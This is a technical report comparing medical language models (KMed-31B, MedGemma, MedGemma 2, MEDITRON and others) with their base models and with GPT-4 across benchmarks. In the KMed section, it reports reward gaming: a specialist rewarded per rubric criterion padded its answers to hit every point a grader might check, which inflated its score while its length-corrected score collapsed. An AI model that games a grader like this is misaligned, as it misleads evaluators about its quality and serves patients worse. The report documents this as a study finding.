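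The first three specialists learned by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and each earns a reward R of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if not. The training program then compares each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (R − mean reward of the others) / (standard deviation of the others)

A positive advantage makes the words of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. For a right answer, 3 of the other 15 are also right, so their mean is 0.2 and the advantage is about 2. For a wrong answer, the advantage is about −0.6. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the uncommon right answers and more weakly away from the many wrong ones.

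If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore dropped the MedMCQA questions that Gemma 4 answered correctly in all ten tries or in none.

### Teaching conversation

NAVER used Gemma 4 to generate the consultations for training the fourth specialist. The cases follow the skills list of the Korean medical licensing exam, which covers 48 common situations in primary care, except that the team left out breaking bad news. For each consultation, the simulator keeps a private record of what the user knows but hasn't mentioned. A simulated patient may ask about a headache and bring up a new symptom only two messages later, or only if the assistant asks. Simulated clinicians ask for help with patient care, paperwork and research.

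Training then went through three stages:

1. The specialist imitated 50,000 replies by Kimi-K3, another company's model, to clinicians' requests. The team had told Kimi-K3 to ask for missing facts that could change the answer and to check whether the request rested on a mistake.
2. It wrote its own replies to 10,000 requests, half from patients and half from clinicians. Kimi-K3 had written a rubric for each one, and Gemma 4 gave each reply a single overall rating.
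3. For 2,000 requests, Gemma 4 wrote new rubrics during training, after seeing the specialist's current replies next to replies from four other models. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a reply met.

With reasoning off, the specialist model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 22.95 to 30.50 after the first training stage, 42.97 after the second and 46.04 after the third. So most of the improvement came from scored practice rather than imitation.

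The team also compared two ways of rating answers in the second stage. They trained two versions of the specialist with reasoning on, one on the number of criteria its answers met and the other on the judge's overall impression. The first scored higher on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but its answers had grown to about twice the length, and after a correction for length it scored 3.82 against 31.94. It had learned to cover every point a grader might look for, which raised its score but made its answers tiresome for patients. The team chose the overall rating for the second stage, though they went back to counting criteria in the short third stage.

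### Merging the specialists

A hospital wants one model, not four. NAVER merged its specialists by distillation, in which a student model learns from the token probabilities of a teacher. The student, a fresh copy of Gemma 4, writes an answer to a practice question, and the specialist for that kind of question assesses every token of it. In ordinary distillation, the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities. NAVER instead measured how far the specialist had moved from an older relative, the version of Gemma 4 from before instruction tuning:

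Δ(token) = log p(token | specialist) − log p(token | older model)

In an invented example, a patient asks how much ibuprofen to take, and the reply can start with "Take" or "Which", as in "Which other medicines do you use?" The older model gives "Which" a probability of 0.2 and the conversation specialist gives it 0.8, so Δ is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. For "Take", the probabilities are reversed and Δ is −1.39. The training program subtracts the average Δ, weighted by the student's probabilities, which is zero if the student gives the two words equal probability. It then makes "Which" more likely.

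Once the student gives "Which" a probability of 0.9, above the specialist's 0.8, ordinary distillation would lower that probability while Δ would still raise it. The program ignores tokens where the two disagree, so that Δ doesn't keep pushing the student past the specialist.

The team repeated the process without the open-question specialist to train a second version of the model, which reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, KMed-31B scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 23.80 for Gemma 4, and 59.18 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 41.97. Its four exam scores each changed by at most 0.26 points.

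To test whether the separate specialists were worth training, the team also trained one model on all four tasks together, with reasoning off. Four of its exam figures below are calculated from percentages that NAVER published.

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Best specialist | Trained together | KMed-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 | 46.04 | 43.57 | 41.87 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 | 59.62 | 58.25 | 50.20 |
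| MedXpertQA (text) | 53.86 | 56.63 | 50.6 | 56.32 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 75.89 | 76.91 | 74.5 | 76.06 |
| NEJM AI QA | 75.54 | 77.17 | 75.7 | 78.03 |
| MedQA | 93.08 | 94.34 | 93.0 | 94.38 |
| Average | 59.87 | n/a | 65.93 | 66.14 |

The two methods tie on average but have different weaknesses. The jointly trained model did better in conversation, by 8 points on HealthBench Professional, but scored more than 3 points below Gemma 4 on MedXpertQA. KMed-31B improved on every test but lost much of what the conversation specialist had learned.

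The loss on exams seems to have come from imitating Kimi-K3's replies rather than from joint training. The jointly trained model started from the copy that had imitated those replies, which already scored 5.61 points below Gemma 4 on MedXpertQA, and joint training recovered 2.33 of those points. KMed-31B avoided the imitation stage by starting from an untouched Gemma 4. When NAVER repeated the experiment on Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on, joint training lowered the MedXpertQA score by only 0.90 points and raised the other five scores. On Gemma 4, ordinary distillation averaged 65.95, nearly as high as NAVER's version. These results therefore support keeping the exam tasks away from the dialogue imitation more strongly than they support this particular way of merging.

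Longer answers account for much of KMed-31B's gain over Gemma 4 in conversation. With reasoning off, KMed-31B's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters. The length correction subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, which leaves KMed-31B at 25.25 and Gemma 4 at 18.50 and reduces the gain from 18.92 points to 6.75. On HealthBench Professional, the gain falls less, from 12.28 points to 8.93.

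On HealthBench Hard, with reasoning off, the rubric score for taking account of the user's situation rose from 8.95 to 36.22, and the score for completeness rose from 21.41 to 45.79. Accuracy rose less, from 34.90 to 43.98, and clarity of communication fell slightly. The model asks more questions and covers more, roughly as one would expect after practice with patients who withhold information.

### MedGemma 2 and the patient's record

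KMed-31B's training did not include looking things up in patient records, which takes up much of a doctor's day. With reasoning off, the model even became slightly worse than Gemma 4 at calling other software. Google, by contrast, has expanded its medical models' use of other software. The first MedGemma, described in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), adapted Gemma 3 to medical text and images and mostly answered questions about them. MedGemma 2, which Mohta and Golden (2026) announced in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December, can also send requests to other programs.

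If a doctor asks whether a drug dose is safe for a patient's kidneys, MedGemma 2 can write a database query for the patient's age, weight and latest creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. It can then write a few lines of code for the standard formula that estimates the clearance rate, and a separate, sealed-off program runs the code. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.4, the formula gives (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4) = 50 millilitres a minute, about half the normal rate. The program does the arithmetic, so the model can go wrong only by fetching the wrong value, choosing the wrong formula or misreading the result.

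It still does so fairly often. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, 自由時報, in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), published Google's results for both sizes of the model:

| Test | Gemma 4, larger | MedGemma 2 26B | Gemma 4, small | MedGemma 2 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (record lookup, calculations, orders) | 81.3% | 86.3% | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified (clinical formulas) | 66.2% | 72.8% | 37.9% | 59.1% |

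The larger model fails about one in seven record tasks and gets more than a quarter of the formula questions wrong. The medical training helped most with the small model's calculations, where the base model was weakest.

The Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica reports in *MedGemma 2* (2026) that the small model also scored 82.3% on MedQA, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor. Both the medical training and the base model changed, from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 in the latter case, so the gain can't be credited to the medical training alone.

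Google trained both sizes of MedGemma 2 on licensed or de-identified medical data, including health records, papers, scans, heart tracings and videos of operations. The 26B model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it fast, but a hospital still needs about 58 gigabytes of memory to hold it. E4B is for laptops and phones and can write up a doctor's recorded dictation. A compressed version runs offline in 4 to 5 gigabytes, but Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for it. A clinic with no internet connection, which has the most to gain from this version, would have to test its accuracy before using it.

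## Does extra medical training make a model better than the one it started from?

Extra medical training did not improve most of the open medical models released in 2023 and 2024. A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University compared ten of them with the general models their developers started from, and the medical version tied or lost far more often than it won. Google's MedGemma, released in 2025, beats its base model on exam questions, but Google trained it on answers to such questions, while most of the earlier developers relied on medical papers.

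### Why earlier comparisons misled

To measure what medical training adds, researchers need to compare a medical model with the exact base model it came from, which has the same size and design. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found that developers had often made other comparisons. The makers of Clinical Camel compared their 70-billion-parameter model with GPT-4. The MEDITRON group compared their model's score after fine-tuning on MedMCQA with Clinical Camel's zero-shot score. Jeong and colleagues checked seven releases of medical text models. The developers had not compared the model with its base in three of them, and none had tested whether a difference could be due to chance.

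Using one prompt for every model can also mislead. Changes that mean nothing to a person, such as the punctuation around the word "Question", can change a model's score, and the layout that suits one model rarely suits another. On one test, Clinical Camel did best with double asterisks around the word and an equals sign after it, while its base, Llama 2 70B, did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the layout and worked examples that suited Clinical Camel, it beat its base on 6 of 11 knowledge tests and lost on none. When they gave each model its own best prompt, Clinical Camel beat its base on none of the 11 tests and lost on 4.

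For their main comparison, they therefore chose the prompt separately for each model and test. They combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of three worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions, and kept the highest-scoring one. For zero-shot tests, they varied only the layout.

### How large a gap must be

Jeong and colleagues used the bootstrap to separate real gaps from chance. For a test with 1,273 questions, a program draws 1,273 questions from it at random, allowing repeats, and subtracts the original model's score on that draw from the medical model's. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero, loses if the whole interval is below zero, and ties otherwise.

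A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose two models take MedQA's 1,273 questions, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other wrong. Only those 127 questions affect the gap. If the models were equally good, each of the 127 would be like a coin toss, and the 95% margin for the gap would be

1.96 × √(d/n) = 1.96 × √(0.10/1273) = 1.7 percentage points

where d is the share of questions on which they differ and n is the number of questions. That is about 22 questions. If the medical model took 75 of the 127 and its base took 52, the gap of 1.8 points would count as a win. A split of 74 to 53 would be a tie.

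Weaker models tend to disagree on more questions, so a larger gain is needed to count as a win. If they disagree on 30% of questions, the required margin is 3.0 points. Training on papers and textbooks raised PMC-LLaMA 13B's MedQA score by 2.67 points, which would be a win at the lower rate of disagreement but a tie at 30%.

How researchers choose prompts and account for chance can reverse the conclusion. When Jeong and colleagues chose prompts to suit only the medical models and counted any lead as a win, the medical models won 74.2% of the zero-shot comparisons on knowledge questions. When they chose prompts for each model separately and used bootstrapping to account for chance, the figure fell to 9.0%.

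### Ten medical models against their bases

The ten models included MEDITRON, OpenBioLLM, BioMistral, Clinical Camel, two generations of Med42 and BioMedGPT-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on papers. The group counts 22 text datasets, although its appendix lists 21. Thirteen test medical knowledge: MedMCQA, PubMedQA, two versions of MedQA and nine subjects from MMLU, a large collection of general exam questions. The other eight use clinical notes. In some, the model must decide whether a patient's hospital note shows diabetes or asthma, and in others it must work out what an abbreviation means in its sentence. The group left out cases where a medical model had already trained on the test's practice questions, which excluded the Med42 models from all the knowledge tests.

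| Questions | Setting | Comparisons (calculated) | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | zero-shot | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge | 3-shot | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | zero-shot | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | 3-shot | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The first version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered only the knowledge questions and reported a 12.1% win rate in the 3-shot setting. The difference from 12.4% seems to come from averaging the seven models' percentages instead of pooling the comparisons.

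Two small models account for most of the 3-shot losses on knowledge questions. BioMedGPT-LM lost on 12 of its 13 tests and MEDITRON 7B on 10. The other five models together won 11 comparisons, lost 12 and tied 40. Medical training therefore usually made no detectable difference to those five, but it left the two small models much worse. The 89 comparisons were not corrected for multiple testing, so chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses.

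Three models did better than the rest in at least one setting. The table shows their wins and losses, calculated from the published percentages. The remaining tests were ties.

| Medical model | Knowledge, 3-shot | Notes, zero-shot | Notes, 3-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 6 won, 0 lost of 13 | 1 won, 4 lost of 8 | 1 won, 2 lost of 3 |
| Med42-v1 70B | not compared | 6 won, 0 lost of 8 | 2 won, 0 lost of 3 |
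| Clinical Camel 70B | 0 won, 4 lost of 11 | 7 won, 0 lost of 8 | 0 won, 2 lost of 3 |

BioMistral was the only model to beat its base model on knowledge questions in both settings, but both models scored poorly. It mostly did worse than its base model on hospital notes, which are very different from the papers it was trained on.

Jeong and colleagues think the zero-shot results on clinical notes may overstate the advantage of Med42-v1 and Clinical Camel over their base model, Llama 2 70B. The base model had no instruction tuning, while the medical training of the other two had also taught them to respond to prompts. Worked examples give the base model a pattern to follow, and Clinical Camel's lead disappeared when they were added. Med42-v1 still won on two of three tests, so the difference in instruction tuning doesn't fully explain its lead. The 3-shot tests also left out the long hospital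 notes, on which the two medical models had led by around 20 points, because three worked examples would not have fitted into the prompt.

### Newly published cases

The knowledge tests are old and public, so some of the models may have trained on them. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that medical developers had probably not used, and chose 140 recent multiple-choice case challenges from JAMA and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

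| Medical model | JAMA | NEJM | General model | JAMA | NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDITRON 7B | 12.9% | 4.9% | Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | 49.3% | 38.9% | Llama 2 70B Chat | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| Med42 70B | 52.9% | 56.5% | Llama 2 70B Chat | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| BioMistral 7B | 27.9% | 37.2% | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 52.1% | 46.4% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 17.9% | 30.0% | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.1% | 64.3% |
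| OpenBioLLM 70B | 66.4% | 74.1% | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 65.0% | 74.6% |

The early models PMC-LLaMA 7B, MEDITRON 7B and MedAlpaca 7B at first produced nothing comprehensible. The team moved the case to the end of the prompt and, for PMC-LLaMA, also switched to its developers' recommended sampling settings. PMC-LLaMA then answered 4.3% of the JAMA cases and 2.3% of the NEJM cases correctly. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so these scores mostly reflect a failure to give a usable answer. They are a reason for caution about using the model unmodified in a chat interface, but a poor measure of its medical knowledge, since the 7B version had no instruction tuning.

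Most of these medical models were not trained from the exact model they are paired with. Dorfner and colleagues tested the chat versions of the general models, but according to Jeong and colleagues, MEDITRON, Clinical Camel and OpenBioLLM 8B all came from base versions, which had not been instruction-tuned. BioMistral came from version 0.1 of Mistral's model, not 0.2. Part of each gap therefore reflects Meta's or Mistral's instruction tuning. Llama 3 8B Instruct still got twice as many NEJM cases right as OpenBioLLM 8B, which matters to a hospital choosing between the two. OpenBioLLM 70B did come from the model in its row, and the two finished two cases apart on each set, with each model ahead on one.

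The same two models differed much more on LongHealth, a test that uses 20 long, fictional patient records. When the record contained the answer, OpenBioLLM 70B scored only slightly below Llama 3, its base model. When the answer was missing and the model had to recognize this, OpenBioLLM scored 62.9% and Llama 3 scored 91.7%. A doctor who asks about drug allergies, for example, needs to know if the record doesn't list any.

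### MedGemma and Gemma 3

Google's own comparison gives the best case for medical training. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google trained the text-only version of MedGemma with 27 billion parameters to imitate a large teacher model's answers, then used reinforcement learning. The questions came from the training sets of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and four smaller datasets, plus about 200,000 that the teacher model had generated. Google added no medical papers or books for this version. It also trained the 4B version on medical images.

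Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, published these scores in *Nature Medicine* in October:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| MedMCQA | 45.7 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 72.4 |
| PubMedQA | 68.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |

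The gains on MedQA and MedMCQA are far too large to be chance. But Google trained MedGemma on the training questions from the first three tests. It kept MedXpertQA out of the training, and the 4B model gained only 2.6 points on that test, compared with 11.7 on MedQA. Much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the tests it was trained for.

MedGemma 27B scored 10 points higher than Gemma 3 27B on MedXpertQA, but only MedGemma is labeled "with test-time scaling". Test-time scaling means using more computation on each answer, as in the majority voting that raised Llama 2 70B's MedQA score. It might have helped Gemma 3 as well, so the gain is weaker evidence of broader improvement than it would be if both models had worked under the same conditions.

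In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) independently tested MedGemma and Gemma 3 on their own machines with the same prompts. MedGemma led by 4.6 points when the models had to answer at once, and by 15.7 points when each model reasoned through a question five times and its most common answer counted. So MedGemma's advantage is real, but a test that asks only for the answer letter shows less than a third of it. Jeong and colleagues had their models pick an option without reasoning first, so their results may understate the value of medical training for models that learned from reasoned answers, although few of the models they tested had been trained that way.

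Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also used 655 questions from Israel's 2022 specialist exams, which are less likely than US questions to be in a model's training data. No version of MedGemma or Gemma 3 reached the 65% pass mark with any prompt. NAVER, the maker of KMed-31B, later reported 75.5% for Google's next general model, Gemma 4 31B, on a test drawn from the same exams. The prompts differed, but it seems a hospital would have gained more from the next general model than from the medical version of the old one. MedGemma 2 is built on Gemma 4.

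The evidence on free-text answers is more limited. Sellergren and colleagues had three physicians rate each answer to a set of open-ended questions. The physicians marked 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers as inaccurate, compared with 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's. Google lists 130 such questions, which would make about 390 ratings per model. The margin of error on the difference would then be at least 5 points, so the 3.1-point gap could easily be due to chance.

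### Why medical training helps some models and hurts others

Many of the medical models' losses in the Carnegie Mellon study seem to come from how they answered rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests, limiting both models in each pair to printing an option letter. On 3-shot knowledge questions, the medical models' losses fell from 34 to 13 out of 89, while their wins hardly changed, from 11 to 10. BioMedGPT-LM improved most. On hospital notes, it had often refused to answer or written irrelevant text, and it had lost on all eight zero-shot tests. When limited to option letters, it won on four and lost on three.

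Continued pretraining on papers trains a model to continue the text of papers, which may weaken its earlier training in following instructions. BioMedGPT-LM may also have done poorly partly because its makers published few details on how to prompt it.

Dorfner and colleagues suspected a broader problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities during further training. As possible evidence, they noted that models given only fine-tuning had fallen less far behind their base models than those given continued pretraining. Their case scores don't show this pattern. OpenBioLLM 8B, which they classed as fine-tuned only, was 39 points behind its base on the JAMA cases, a bigger gap than for BioMistral or MEDITRON 7B, which had continued pretraining. Their LongHealth result is better evidence that further training can harm more than a model's answer format, since OpenBioLLM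 70B answered questions about the records nearly as well as its base but was much worse at noticing missing information.

Both groups favour a simpler explanation for the ties, which is that the base models had already trained on the same literature. Developers of general models commonly use public collections such as S2ORC, the source of the papers for PMC-LLaMA and MEDITRON. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The whole MEDITRON training mixture, at 48 billion tokens, is equal to 0.3% of that, and Llama 3's training data probably already included most of it.

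If this is right, medical training should help more when the data are new to the base model, and results with images suggest that it does. Jeong and colleagues tested two medical models trained on pictures and captions from published papers and textbooks. With three examples in the prompt, these models tied with their bases in 13 of 16 comparisons. Google trained MedGemma on over 33 million medical images with text, most of them from its own collections. The 4B model graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 64.9% of photographs, compared with 14.4% for its base, Gemma 3 4B. MedGemma had trained on other photographs from the same source, which helps a lot. But it also gained 15.5 points on chest X-rays from a hospital dataset that Google had not used in training.

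Training on a task helps when the base model has had little practice at it. In PMC-LLaMA's ablation, most of the MedQA gain came from instruction tuning rather than further pretraining on medical text. The two generations of Med42 fit the same pattern, though both were trained on data that included medical exam questions with answers. The first version started from raw Llama 2 and beat it on hospital notes. The 70B second version started from a Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and it scored below that model on two of three 3-shot tests. KMed-31B, whose base model already scored 93% on MedQA, improved little on exams but a good deal in conversation.

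Medical training doesn't always improve performance on related tasks, however. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that checks each statement in a medical answer against guidelines. Its sensitivity (the share of real problems it caught) was 83% with MedGemma 27B, compared with 46% with Gemma 3 27B. But OpenBioLLM 70B did worse than Llama 3 70B, at 33% compared with 61%. A medical Qwen model and a general one differed by one percentage point.

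Jeong and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of extra training on medical text from the effect of practice on test questions. They fine-tuned each medical model and the model it started from on a test's own training questions. The medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons on knowledge questions, tied 12 and lost none. Even BioMedGPT-LM won on three of its four tests, which suggests that it had learned something from the papers it was trained on that prompting did not reveal. The average gain was only 1.6 points, and the models built on Llama 3 won less often than most of those built on Llama 2.

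On clinical notes, 68 of the 75 fine-tuned pairs of medical and general models tied. The group fine-tuned with LoRA, and adjusting all the weights might have given different results. They also tested only questions with fixed answers, so a medical model could still write better advice or summaries. But several of the note tests had fewer than 500 training examples, and the general models did well on them after fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to identify patients with diabetes from their notes could label a few hundred records and fine-tune a general model, and would have little reason to look for a medical one.

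## How did the early open medical models compare with GPT-class systems?

GPT-4 scored far higher than the open models of 2023 and early 2024, both medical and general, on exam questions about patients. Open models did better when researchers could train them on thousands of examples of one narrow task, though much smaller and older programs often did better still. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no special medical training, was the first open model to match GPT-4 on difficult diagnoses, in tests from August 2024.

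### The mark GPT-4 set

In March 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the public tests and on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. They bought the practice questions from the board that produces the exam, and GPT-4 is less likely to have trained on them because they are behind a paywall.

| Official material | Questions | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five examples |
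|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments | 2,173 | 49.1% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Sample exam | 376 | 56.9% | 84.3% | 86.7% |

GPT-3.5 scored below the 60% pass mark on both, and GPT-4 passed easily. The paper's introduction calls the 86.7% scores zero-shot, but its tables show they came from prompts with five examples.

About one in seven of the self-assessment questions refers to a picture or graph, which this version of GPT-4 could not see. It still answered 68% of these questions correctly zero-shot. One describes a man who for ten years has had heartburn after late or spicy meals, and mentions a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 correctly chose the mechanism behind acid reflux from the history alone. That is sensible reasoning, but it also means a model can score well on these exams without all the evidence a doctor would want.

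GPT-4's confidence was also a much better guide than GPT-3.5's to whether an answer was correct. When GPT-4 gave an option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Those results came from simple prompts. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) introduced a more elaborate method called Medprompt. For each test question, Medprompt finds the most similar questions in the training set and adds them to the prompt as worked examples, with explanations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then answers the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer is used as the final one. With this method GPT-4 scored above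 90% on MedQA, about 9 points more than with simple prompts. The group had set aside a fifth of each test until the end, and GPT-4 scored about the same on that part.

Medprompt also let GPT-4 make some use of the practice questions that PMC-LLaMA and MEDITRON had trained on, and GPT-4's lead over MEDITRON-70B's best reported score grew to about 20 points. Open models have since passed GPT-4's early scores. Even the small MedGemma 2 E4B scores 82.3% on MedQA, slightly above the 81.4% GPT-4 scored with five examples in 2023.

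### Twelve biomedical datasets

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these early models. It appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, but the group posted a first version in May 2023, and the GPT models it covers date from June 2023.

The group compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 13B and PMC-LLaMA 13B on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task. Two datasets test question answering. The others involve finding the names of chemicals or diseases in a text, identifying how two substances are related, sorting papers by topic, summarizing research, and rewriting it in plain language.

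The group did not test every model under the same conditions. They prompted the two GPT models with zero, one or five examples and did not fine-tune them. They tested LLaMA 2 both with prompts and after fine-tuning on each dataset's training set. They tested PMC-LLaMA only after fine-tuning, so the study can't show how the released version would have answered a doctor's question.

For comparison, they also listed the best published results from before large language models, which came from fine-tuned versions of two much smaller kinds of language model, BERT and BART. BERT models typically label text, and BART models can also write it.

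The score for question answering is the percentage correct. For finding names and relations and for sorting papers, it is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's findings that are right) with recall (the share of the true items that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One fine-tuned BERT model correctly found 863 of the 960 disease names in a test set and marked 111 other pieces of text by mistake. Its precision was 863/974, or 88.6%, and its recall was 863/960, or 89.9%, which gives an F1 of 89.2%. A name counts only if the model marks exactly the right words, so marking "kidney injury" when the text has "acute kidney injury" earns no credit.

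| Dataset and task | Older fine-tuned model | GPT-3.5, five examples | GPT-4, five examples | LLaMA 2 13B, fine-tuned | PMC-LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 42.0 | 52.1 | 76.5 | 44.6 | 39.8 |
| PubMedQA | 73.4 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| BC5CDR, chemical names | 95.0 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| NCBI Disease, disease names | 90.9 | 43.1 | 63.9 | 86.8 | 83.5 |
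| ChemProt, chemicals and proteins | 73.4 | 17.6 | 37.6 | 46.1 | 31.1 |
| DDI2013, drug interactions | 79.2 | 17.1 | 32.8 | 62.2 | 57.0 |
| HoC, cancer topics | 88.8 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 42.2 |
| LitCovid, COVID-19 topics | 89.2 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 42.7 |

GPT-4's clearest lead was on MedQA, where it scored 32 points higher than fine-tuned LLaMA 2. Even after fine-tuning on 10,178 practice questions, LLaMA 2 scored below GPT-3.5. On PubMedQA, which gives the model the abstract to read, both fine-tuned open models scored higher than GPT-4, although PMC-LLaMA led by only one point.

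The older models beat the best of the newer ones on all six other datasets in the table, by 3.5 to 27 points. These tasks have fixed labels and plenty of training examples, and they need little reasoning. A research group that wanted to extract every drug name from a million abstracts would therefore have done better with a small fine-tuned model than with GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues used the first step of Medprompt to give GPT-4 the five training papers most similar to each new one as examples. This raised its LitCovid score to 70.6, almost 10 points higher than with five fixed examples but still well below the older model's score. The same method did little for finding names or relations.

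The fine-tuned BART model beat GPT-4 on the usual automatic score for summaries, but doctors' ratings were mixed. On PubMed articles, BART scored 43.2 and GPT-4 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Two resident doctors gave 50 of the summaries marks out of 5, without knowing which model had written them. They rated GPT-4 slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.76) and higher for readability (4.73 against 4.05), but lower for completeness (3.57 against 4.02). LLaMA 2, without fine-tuning, did worst on all three.

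### Did PMC-LLaMA beat LLaMA 2?

After the same fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 scored higher than PMC-LLaMA on 11 of the 12 datasets in the published table, although the text of the paper gives the number as 10. PMC-LLaMA led only on rewriting medical reviews in plain language, by 0.15 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that continued pretraining on medical text had brought no significant improvement.

The result is useful for choosing which model to fine-tune, but it is a weak test of medical pretraining because the study did not test the first LLaMA, PMC-LLaMA's base model. PMC-LLaMA's 27-point deficit on cancer topics is also hard to explain by a lack of medical knowledge, since the task only requires a model to choose among ten labels.

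The MedQA score raises another doubt. The group write that they reproduced the PMC-LLaMA paper's results, but their evidence is PubMedQA, where they got 76.8% against the original 77.9%. On MedQA they got 39.8%, while the PMC-LLaMA paper reported 56.4%. They used the five-option version, which is harder than the usual four-option one, but in the tests by Nori and colleagues the extra option lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 6 points and GPT-4's by only 4. Most of the 17-point difference therefore has some other cause. The second round of fine-tuning may have undone some of what PMC-LLaMA had learned from its own instruction tuning.

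The paper marks LLaMA 2's leads on both question-answering tests as statistically significant. It compared the two models' scores on 100 random samples of 30 questions, but with enough samples this method would make even a trivial gap look significant. A more cautious calculation uses the number of questions in each test. If only one of the two models answered correctly on 20% of PubMedQA's 500 questions, the margin of error on the gap would be 3.9 points, slightly more than LLaMA 2's lead of 3.6. The 4.9-point lead on MedQA is more secure because that test has 1,273 questions.

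### Missing, inconsistent and invented answers

Chen and colleagues also read the models' raw output on three datasets and counted three kinds of failure. They called an answer missing if the model gave none, inconsistent if it came in the wrong format, and hallucinated if it did not address the request at all.

LLaMA 2 had the most failures when it got no examples. On cancer topics, 102 of its 315 answers (32%) were hallucinated and another 69 (22%) were inconsistent. On ChemProt, 506 of its 16,943 answers (3%) were hallucinated and 2,376 (14%) were inconsistent. On MedQA, 402 of its 1,273 answers (32%) were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 had a few failures. GPT-4 had none on the first two datasets and a few missing answers on MedQA.

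In some of the answers that the group counted as hallucinated, LLaMA 2 congratulated the user on choosing the right option or returned a sentence with a blank to fill in. Most of these failures were not false medical statements, so the 32% figure does not measure how often LLaMA 2 invented medical facts. GPT-4 may still have invented some, even though the group counted none of its answers as hallucinated.

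The failures were also easy to reduce. With one worked example in the prompt, LLaMA 2's hallucinated answers on cancer topics fell from 102 to none and its inconsistent ones from 69 to 23. After fine-tuning, the group found no failures of any of the three kinds. Format errors don't explain LLaMA 2's low exam scores either, because the researchers picked out its answers by hand where the software might have missed them. It still scored only 25.2% on MedQA zero-shot, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

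### What GPT-4 cost

GPT-4 cost 60 to 100 times as much as GPT-3.5. With five examples in the prompt, 100 short extraction or sorting tasks cost about $2 with GPT-4 and $0.03 with GPT-3.5. For tasks that each involved a whole abstract, the prices were about $10 and $0.16. Summarizing 100 full articles cost $84.02 with GPT-4 and $0.71 with GPT-3.5, and summarizing the entire test set of 6,658 articles would have cost about $5,600 with GPT-4.

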